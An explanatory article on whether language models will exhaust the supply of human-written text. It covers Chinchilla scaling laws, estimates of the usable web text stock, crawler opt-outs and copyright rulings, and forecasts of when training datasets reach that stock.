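# Will Language Models Run Out of Human Text? The Supply of Training Data and the Comparison with Human Learning and Evolution

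## Why might a limited supply of text hold back language models?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their information about language and the world from text that people have written. For years developers improved these models by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. But human writing is harder to buy than chips, and Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues pointed out in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) that training datasets have grown much faster than the stock of text they draw on. "Data wall" is the popular name for the point at which a lack of new human text would stop extra computing power from producing better models.

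Whether such a point exists depends partly on how much a model gains from more text, compared with what it gains from being larger. Researchers have measured both gains.

### The basic terms

A model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that an English token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens.

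The model is a network of simple calculating units. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. The training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains.

Most of that adjusting happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. The process repeats billions or trillions of times. Later stages, called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant or teach it to work through problems.

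Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a large body of text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate it. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much calculation, or another 4 FLOP. Training a model with N parameters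 on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, usually written C ≈ 6ND.

An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. A developer who trains for four epochs on 1 trillion tokens shows the model 4 trillion tokens but needs only 1 trillion tokens of text. The term is unrelated to Epoch AI, the research group that produced both Villalobos studies.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the parameters on a fixed compute budget means halving the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, recommended putting nearly all new compute into larger models. They estimated that the best amount of data grows only as C^0.27, so 100 times the compute requires about 3.5 times the text. On that estimate, a shortage of text was a remote problem. Developers followed the recommendation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and MT-NLG 530 billion, but each trained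 on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their results differed from the earlier study's partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the adjustments to the parameters shrink over a run) for every model, whatever the length of the run. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which distorted the comparison between size and text.

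Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. One of them was to fit a formula to the final loss of all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because human writing is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, D. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, both terms shrink slowly. Ten times as much text cuts B/D^β roughly in half.

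Since the two penalties add up, it makes little sense to drive one of them towards zero while the other stays large. The split with the lowest loss for a given budget, which researchers call compute-optimal, turned out to need about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest is algebra. If D = 20N, then C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D², and the text that a developer needs grows with the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute should pay for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected the requirement for models of several sizes:

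| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 20.2 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 trillion |

By this estimate, GPT-3 should have been trained on about twelve times as much text as it was. The token count in the bottom row is not far below the total usable stock of public human text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at roughly 300 trillion tokens.

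The team then tested the prediction by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to include some of the passages in that collection, so they put more weight on results like the MMLU score.

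This was good evidence, though they acknowledged that it came from a single comparison at large scale. They also saw signs that the trend bends at high compute, which would make the best models even smaller, and every run used less than one epoch of data, so the formula does not account for repeated text. The ratio of 20 to 1 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. A company that will serve a model to millions of people also pays each time the model runs, and a smaller model costs less to run. Many developers therefore overtrain, which means they use fewer parameters and more tokens than the ratio prescribes. Epoch AI estimated that Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B by a factor of ten. Overtraining raises the demand for text above the figures in the table.

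### The argument that text had become the scarce input

Later in 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist drew a conclusion from the formula in a widely read post, *chinchilla's wild implications*: training data would soon become the bottleneck for larger language models. One can see the force of the argument by putting Chinchilla's own numbers into the formula with the published constants. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens,

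L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The limited number of parameters adds 0.083 to the loss, and the limited amount of text adds 0.163, about twice as much. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.018, while doubling the text would lower it by about 0.029. No increase in parameters could lower the loss by more than 0.083. The imbalance is much larger for Gopher, at 0.052 for parameters and 0.251 for text. Developers had competed for years over parameter counts, but according to the formula, most of the avoidable loss came from the limited amount of text.

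These figures are out of date because the constants behind them were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They refitted the same formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original constants fitted the recovered points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had found about 20 by their other two methods and used that ratio to train Chinchilla. Rounding in the published paper explained part of the discrepancy. The rest arose because the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed.

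With the new constants, Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.081 for parameters and 0.075 for text, and doubling either input would lower the loss by about 0.017. Text no longer looks like the scarcer input, as expected for a model whose builders tried to balance the two. Besiroglu and colleagues listed the nostalgebraist post among the works that relied on the faulty values.

The correction leaves most of the argument intact. Gopher still comes out badly short of text on the corrected formula (with loss terms of 0.050 for parameters and 0.132 for text), so the criticism of the models of that period was sound. If anything, the refit supports the square-root rule, since the third method now agrees with the other two. Chinchilla had enough text for its size, but a balanced model with 100 times its compute would still need ten times as much text, and the concern about supply depends only on that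 growth.

### Three claims in one phrase

People use "data wall" for several different claims and often shift between them. For example, *The data wall is important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first observes that the best models already train on nearly all the good text available, then soon raises the possibility of a "hard blocker" that would make much stronger systems very difficult to build. One commenter replied that there is literally no wall, because developers can repeat text, and that the real concern is how much quality they get out of each unit of data. The post and the reply can both be right because they address different claims.

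The most modest claim, exhaustion, is that some training run will use all the usable human text. Whether this happens depends on how the size of the largest training sets compares with the size of the stock. Exhaustion does not by itself imply anything about what models will be able to do afterwards.

A stronger claim is that scarcity lowers the return on compute. If developers cannot find more text, they can use extra compute only to add parameters, which shrinks only one of the two penalties. Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that returns diminish when either parameters or data stay fixed while the other grows. The table below starts from Chinchilla and gives the sum of the two penalties under the corrected Chinchilla formula, first for a developer whose text grows in step with the model and then for one who never has more than 1.4 trillion tokens.

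| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Penalties if text grows | Penalties if text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.079 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.076 |

With fixed text, the first hundredfold increase in compute brings about three quarters of the improvement it would otherwise have brought. The next hundredfold increase brings about a third, and the one after that about a sixth. This calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs it was based on and leaves out repeated text, so only the general pattern deserves much trust: added compute loses value gradually, with no sudden break. Returns could therefore fall well before the text runs out, for instance if the unused text is worse than the text already in use.

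The strongest claim is that progress will stop. The formula partly supports this, because the loss levels off when the amount of text is fixed. Villalobos and colleagues applied the formula, with its original constants, to a stock of 300 trillion tokens. They found that larger models could deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of balanced scaling before the gains flattened out. But the formula describes only the loss in pretraining on one body of text. Concluding that models will stop improving requires the large assumption that nothing else can make them better, including other kinds of data, methods that learn more from the same text, and later stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, neither of which is included in the formula.

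Some well-informed people have long expected text to run out but doubted that this would hold back language models. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues projected that training would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, yet they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. That estimate reflects opinion, since it came from a poll of some of Epoch AI's own staff. Villalobos and colleagues also reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance in 2023 that scaling would stagnate because of a lack of data.

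More recent writers draw much the same distinction. In *A Stargate for Data*, an essay of July 2026, willdepue argues that AI development is entering a "data-limited regime" but still expects existing methods to automate most knowledge work, provided that companies spend enough on collecting new data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that returns are lower but rejects the idea that progress will halt. It argues that the limited supply of good web text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, while new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, kept up the overall pace. Forethought does not measure the lost progress, which would be hard to do because nobody can train a model on the larger internet that the comparison requires.

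## How much human text exists, and how much of it can developers use?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of human text is roughly 300 trillion tokens. They multiplied the number of web pages by the average amount of text on a page, then adjusted for quality and repetition. Some of the inputs were measured, and others are closer to educated guesses.

### Counting the web

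The calculation starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues inferred the size of Google's index from word counts. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, from very common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

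For the amount of text on a page they used Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and they settled on 7,000. (In English, one byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.) A token takes up about 4 bytes. So:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

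The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from their method. They gave each input a range of plausible values, drew from the ranges at random many times and reported the middle result. Two of the ranges are lopsided. The page count could be 2.5 times lower than 250 billion or almost five times higher. Bytes per token could fall from 4 to 2, which would double the number of tokens, but could rise only to 5. Estimates drawn from these ranges therefore tend to exceed 440 trillion.

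Common Crawl's archive holds about 75 billion distinct web addresses. For Common Crawl alone, the same arithmetic gives 131 trillion tokens, close to the published estimate of 130 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the size of the whole web from the user statistics of large platforms. They first estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then assumed that the average user had always written at that rate, scaled the figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, or about ten years of writing at the 2024 rate. It includes text behind logins, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web. It is a weak check on estimates based on page counts, since almost any plausible page count would give a lower total.

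### From raw text to an effective stock

Much of the raw text is spam, duplicated or barely readable. There is no accepted measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text other researchers had discarded to train the best model they could. Marion and colleagues got their best results in a 2023 experiment by training on about 10% of the original crawl. Other teams had filtered less strictly. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of the remaining web text without much loss of performance.

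The second adjustment goes the other way. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and each repeat is worth something, though less than new text. Experiments had put the most that repetition could add at the equivalent of 3 to 15 times the original data. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5, because the top of that range would take a wastefully large number of epochs. Their summary of the study gives a factor of 2 to 5. Middle values for both adjustments roughly reproduce their result:

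510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

This is the effective stock. Only about 100 trillion tokens of it are distinct text, and the rest is credit for repetition.

Researchers know some of the inputs much more precisely than others. The last column of this table divides the top of each range by the bottom.

| Input | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 100–1,200 billion | 12 |
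| Share of text worth keeping | 10–40% | 4 |
| Bytes per token | 2–5 | 2.5 |
| Gain from repetition | 2–5 times | 2.5 |
| Bytes of text per page | 6,100–8,200 | 1.3 |

The page count is the weakest part of the estimate. It relies on the result counts that Google supplies to programmers. Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words, and using those counts would halve the estimated stock. Google also leaves out pages it considers poor, and its index has stayed about the same size for a decade while the number of people online has grown. Villalobos and colleagues expected the index to match the true indexed web only to within a factor of two to five. However, a 2024 article in their reference list puts the index at 400 billion documents, well within their range.

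The share of text worth keeping is uncertain for a different reason, because it depends on how selective developers choose to be, and they will accept worse pages when they run short. Changes in opinion about quality have already moved the estimate more than any new measurement of the web. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, and the group raised its estimate fivefold for that reason alone. Most of the remaining increase came from allowing for repeated use of the same text.

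They give a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the effective stock. Even that looks slightly narrow, because combining the ranges in the table gives roughly 80 trillion to 1,200 trillion if the inputs vary independently.

### A check against open datasets

Companies rarely publish their training data, but several groups have released large datasets built from Common Crawl, which allow a partial test of how much text is usable. If Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens and 10% to 40% is worth keeping, careful filtering should leave 13 trillion to 52 trillion tokens.

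FineWeb, an open dataset of English web text, contains more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so the same filtering in every language might leave about 40 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a much smaller collection of 9.3 trillion tokens, 8.1 trillion of them from Common Crawl, which the developers then cut to a training mix of about 6 trillion. Part of the difference is probably duplicate text, since the Olmo team removed copies across its entire collection. Olmo's web text is also mostly English, and adjusting for other languages in a similar way would bring it to about 18 trillion tokens. Both estimates fall inside the predicted range, with Olmo's near the bottom.

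The test covers only a quarter of the estimate. The other three quarters consist of pages that Google lists but Common Crawl has never collected, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that these resemble the collected pages. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), Ostendorff, of the Common Crawl Foundation, compared how thoroughly Common Crawl had covered each of 5.7 million websites with the share of the site's pages that passed a quality filter. The two were almost unrelated. If anything, good pages were more common on the least-covered sites (20% of pages on the median site) than on those that Common Crawl had collected almost completely (4%). So the missing pages are not all low quality. But Ostendorff located only tens of millions of good pages per crawl, while each monthly crawl gathers 3 to 5 billion pages.

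*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. It also describes two collections that avoid copyrighted material or include only openly licensed works. Common Corpus has 2 trillion tokens, and the Common Pile has 8 terabytes of text, which is also about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each. Each collection is around 2% of the 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, and nearly all the rest belongs to someone who might object to its use.

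### Websites that turn crawlers away

Most owners who object do so through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers are asked not to visit, though compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used training datasets, and used archived copies to trace their rules back to 2016. It counted a domain's text as restricted if the domain completely barred the crawler of at least one AI developer or major web archive.

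In mid-2023, when OpenAI had just begun telling website owners how to block its crawler, about 1% of the text in the three datasets was restricted. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the domains that supplied the most text, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the change. Nearly 45% of the text from news sites among these large domains was restricted.

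These figures overstate what any one company lost. On the largest domains in one of the datasets, owners had barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Google's AI crawler from 9.8%, and Meta's from 4.1%. Terms of service could restrict more text. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive terms covering 45% to 55% of the text, though most crawlers ignore such terms and it is unclear how far courts would enforce them.

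Later counts appear inconsistent because they measured different things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million mostly obscure sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

| Count | Date | Share that blocks or opts out |
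|---|---|---|
| Text in three full datasets (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 5–7% |
| Text from their largest domains (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 20–33% |
| Top million websites, OpenAI's crawler (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 10.6% |
| Top thousand websites, OpenAI's crawler (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 25.2% |
| Listed sites in five European countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 0.7–3.8% |

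Popular sites block AI crawlers far more often than ordinary sites do, and publishers block them far more often than retailers do. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that just under 60% of the top 500 news sites block them, compared with below 10% of the top retailers. Lawenda's low rates are also slight underestimates because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, such a list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

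Lawenda also found that 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list were default settings of a web platform or hosting company, which the site's owner may never have looked at. One company can therefore opt thousands of sites out at once. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers in 2025, along with a marketplace where crawlers pay for access, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. Cloudflare says that since 15 September 2026 it has blocked training crawlers by default on any page of a new domain that shows advertisements.

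Blocking a crawler does not erase the copies it has already made. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the more educational pages in FineWeb, and found that more than 20% of the text Common Crawl had gathered for it before 2024 came from domains that now refuse Common Crawl's crawler. Anyone with the old dataset still has that text, but Common Crawl could not collect it again today without ignoring the sites' instructions. Newer crawls were more educational by FineWeb-Edu's standard, which 8.3% of FineWeb text met before 2022 and 9.7% met afterwards. Reliable news became scarcer, however, and the share of text from outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one.

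Robots.txt has therefore changed the mix of available text more than it has reduced the total. Losing even a third of all distinct text would be minor compared with the tenfold uncertainty in the size of the stock. The total would fall further if voluntary signals became legally binding, as they partly have in the European Union. EU law allows text mining unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect that choice.

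### Copyright and the market for old books

In the United States the question is whether training counts as fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the courts had not settled it by November 2026. The main rulings so far have reached different conclusions, partly because the cases were so different.

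Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) summarises two 2025 cases in which trial judges sided with developers of language models, with reservations. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria also found fair use, but warned that a stronger case might succeed if it showed that a flood of AI output was reducing demand for the original works.

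The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had used 25,000 of Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a rival legal search tool. One reason for the decision was that ROSS could have used the judicial opinions themselves, which are free. Another was the harm to the market for licensing such summaries as training data, as National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains. The second reason could matter in other cases, because many kinds of text are now licensed for training. But ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages, and the court explicitly left generative AI out of its ruling. The consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending.

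Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk"). Together, the ruling and settlement give developers a clear incentive to buy books instead of downloading pirated ones. Anthropic was already buying books through Project Panama, a secret programme that began in early 2024, according to court documents. The company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books, and contractors cut off the spines, scanned the pages and sent the paper for recycling.

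Others may be following. ISBNdb, which runs a large book database, now offers to find AI developers between 1,000 and 1 million second-hand books per order, and booksellers have noticed a surge in large, oddly random orders. But Jacobs points out in *AI firms are quietly buying and destroying millions of printed books* that no one has confirmed which companies are placing these orders. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) reports almost no verifiable source for the viral claim that scanners are destroying the last copies of eighteenth-century works. One known request, for 3,001 titles, was mostly for academic books from 2020 and 2021.

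Books add less text than the interest in them suggests. Villalobos and colleagues' figures for Books3, a collection of digitised books, imply about 140,000 tokens per book. At that length, two million scanned books would supply about 0.3 trillion tokens, and the pirated library in the *Bartz* case, which TMTPost puts at 7 million books, would supply about 1 trillion. Even ISBNdb's entire catalogue of 111 million books would come to less than 16 trillion tokens, and many of its entries are presumably different editions of the same work. Developers want books mainly because they are long and carefully edited, and because a machine cannot have written the ones printed before 2022.

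### Private messages and closed platforms

There is far more text in places that crawlers cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues made rough estimates for several of them. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who each write an average of one post and five comments a month, or around 100 trillion tokens in total over a decade. The researchers divided this by Facebook's 3.6% share of web traffic to get about 3,000 trillion tokens for all such platforms. The same method gave 1,370 trillion starting from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit. They took the geometric mean, 760 trillion, and warned that it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, which seems fair given the twentyfold spread between the four results.

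Private messages may amount to even more. In 2020, Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day, and messages in one sample averaged about 5.7 words. Villalobos and colleagues converted this to 4.5 tokens per message and estimated 165 trillion tokens a year, or more than a quadrillion in total. They seem to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token where they should have divided. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message, or 260 trillion tokens a year. They estimated another 625 trillion tokens a year from email, assuming that one message in ten is unique and 50 words long.

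The estimated stock of private text is several times larger than the indexed web, but Villalobos and colleagues left it out of the effective stock for several reasons. Training on private messages would seriously breach privacy and invite lawsuits. Competing companies hold the text, so no single developer could use all of it. A large share consists of short remarks that make little sense outside the conversation. Villalobos and colleagues also suspected that social media posts are much worse training material than ordinary web pages, although nobody has published a good measurement for chat messages.

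### Languages with little open text

Closed platforms are a particular problem for developers in China. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports figures from the tracking firm W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English. Much of what Chinese speakers write online is on apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with outside developers.

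If 1.3% of the indexed web is in Chinese, it contains less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese text before filtering and perhaps 1.3 trillion afterwards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in all languages. The true amount of Chinese text could be several times larger than these estimates, because measurements of language shares are unreliable. Villalobos and colleagues found that estimates for English ranged from 20% to 59%, and they suspected that both Google and Common Crawl under-represent the non-Western web. Still, a model that had to learn mainly from open Chinese text would have run short of data long ago. Chinese developers make up part of the shortfall with machine translation and synthetic data, as TMTPost notes. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing,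 healthcare and finance.

### New text, and who writes it

The web keeps growing, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that its stock of human text would increase by up to 10% a year. But language models write a rising share of new pages. TMTPost cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for the estimate that AI has written 51.72% of newly published web content since early 2025, up from almost none before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The estimate can't be as precise as two decimal places suggest, because nobody can reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a given page. But if the true share is anywhere near half, human writing is growing only about half as fast as the number of new pages implies. Developers who want to avoid the harm that careless training on AI-written text can do also have to separate it from human text, which is unnecessary for archives from before 2022.

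Developers could also pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or almost 90 trillion tokens, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That output would nearly equal all the distinct usable text on the indexed web. The estimate is generous, because it assumes the writers take no days off and type at a speed few people could keep up while composing useful text.

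Even on those terms, new writing would cost billions of dollars per trillion tokens. Existing text is much cheaper. One publishing executive told reporters that AI companies were offering about $10 per book for a permanent licence, or roughly $70 million per trillion tokens, and complained that this was far too low. Even at thirty times that price, licensing books would cost less than paying the ten million typists. Villalobos and colleagues therefore saw paid writing as useful for small amounts of particular kinds of data, but too expensive a way to enlarge the general stock.

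## When would training use up the supply?

The stock of human text grows by at most about 10% a year, while the largest training datasets have more than doubled every year. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually need the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues give a median forecast of 2028 for this, and an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032.

### Two projections of demand

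The forecast combines two projections, the simpler of which extends the past growth in dataset size. Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size. They found that datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% range of about 1.9 to 3. In 2024 the largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years and pass 1,000 trillion by the end of the decade.

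Datasets cannot keep growing like that unless compute does too, and electricity, chip production and money all limit compute. The other projection therefore starts from the compute that developers are likely to have. It then applies the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to find how much text that compute calls for:

D = √(20C/6)

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a run of that size:

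D = √(20 × 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³, or 41 trillion tokens

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 410 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues projected future compute using an earlier Epoch AI forecast, which includes scenarios where spending on compute rises to 1% of world economic output. The resulting curve closely follows the historical trend until around 2030 and then flattens.

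They averaged the probabilities from the two projections, giving each equal weight. They acknowledged that the historical projection seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute, but thought the mixture fairly represented their uncertainty. In the combined projection, demand reaches the stock in 2028. By then the stock would have grown to around 400 trillion tokens, and training a compute-optimal model on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

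Newer figures give much the same date. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. At that pace, training compute would reach a hundred times that of Grok 4 2.9 years after the model's July 2025 release, in the middle of 2028.

### Why a much larger stock buys little time

If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date when the stock runs out by only 2.6 years. This is why the forecast can have an 80% range of six years even though the size of the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten.

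Revisions to the forecast show the same effect. In 2022 the group expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, and its 2024 summary gives the predicted year as 2024. The group then raised its estimate of usable text about thirtyfold, to 300 trillion tokens. A thirtyfold increase covers 3.9 years of growth in training data, and the forecast date moved later by almost exactly that much.

Other additions to the stock would delay the date by similarly short periods. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that private messages and closed platforms would postpone it by about a year and a half, even if developers could use all of that text. They also converted the web's images and video into token equivalents, at roughly 30 tokens per image or second of video, which gave 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text would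 make the stock about four times as large, enough for 1.6 more years of growth. This estimate assumes that a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text, which nobody has shown.

The date is more sensitive to the growth rate of training datasets, for which Epoch AI has published several estimates. The 2024 study's figure was 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives 2.7, and Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes gives 3.7. Growing from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens takes 3.9 years at the lowest rate and 2.6 at the highest. The highest rate would be hard to sustain. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers keep the same number of tokens per parameter, the amount of text grows by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times, a year. For it to grow faster, developers would have to increase the number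 of tokens per parameter every year.

### The datasets that developers have disclosed

By late 2026 we can compare the forecast with what happened, though only for some models. Most of the disclosed figures come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* collects figures from developers' reports up to February 2026. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4, which came later, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports 33 trillion for the larger of the model's two versions.

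All but one of the models in the table below are sparse, or mixture-of-experts, models. Part of the network is divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Compute depends on these active parameters, so a sparse model can be very large and still take fairly little compute to train. The compute figures for 2024 and 2025 are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for 2026 are six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

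| Model | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens by the formula | Tokens disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (not sparse) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Qwen 3 235B | 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 trillion | 30.5 trillion |
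| GLM-5 | 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 trillion | 33 trillion |

The historical projection puts the largest datasets at about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Disclosed datasets were well above the projection in 2025, when Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens, but none of the 2026 models in the table was trained on that many. If datasets again grew 2.4 times a year, starting from DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens, training would use up the stock in 2029.

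These totals overstate how much human text the models used. They count every token seen in training, including repeats, and some of the data is not human text. About half of Kimi K2.5's total is a mixture of text and images. Arcee trained Trinity Large, also on the tracker's list, on 17 trillion tokens and reported generating more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset. DeepSeek's report names no specific datasets or licence sources, according to The Decoder, so outsiders cannot work out how much of its total is human writing.

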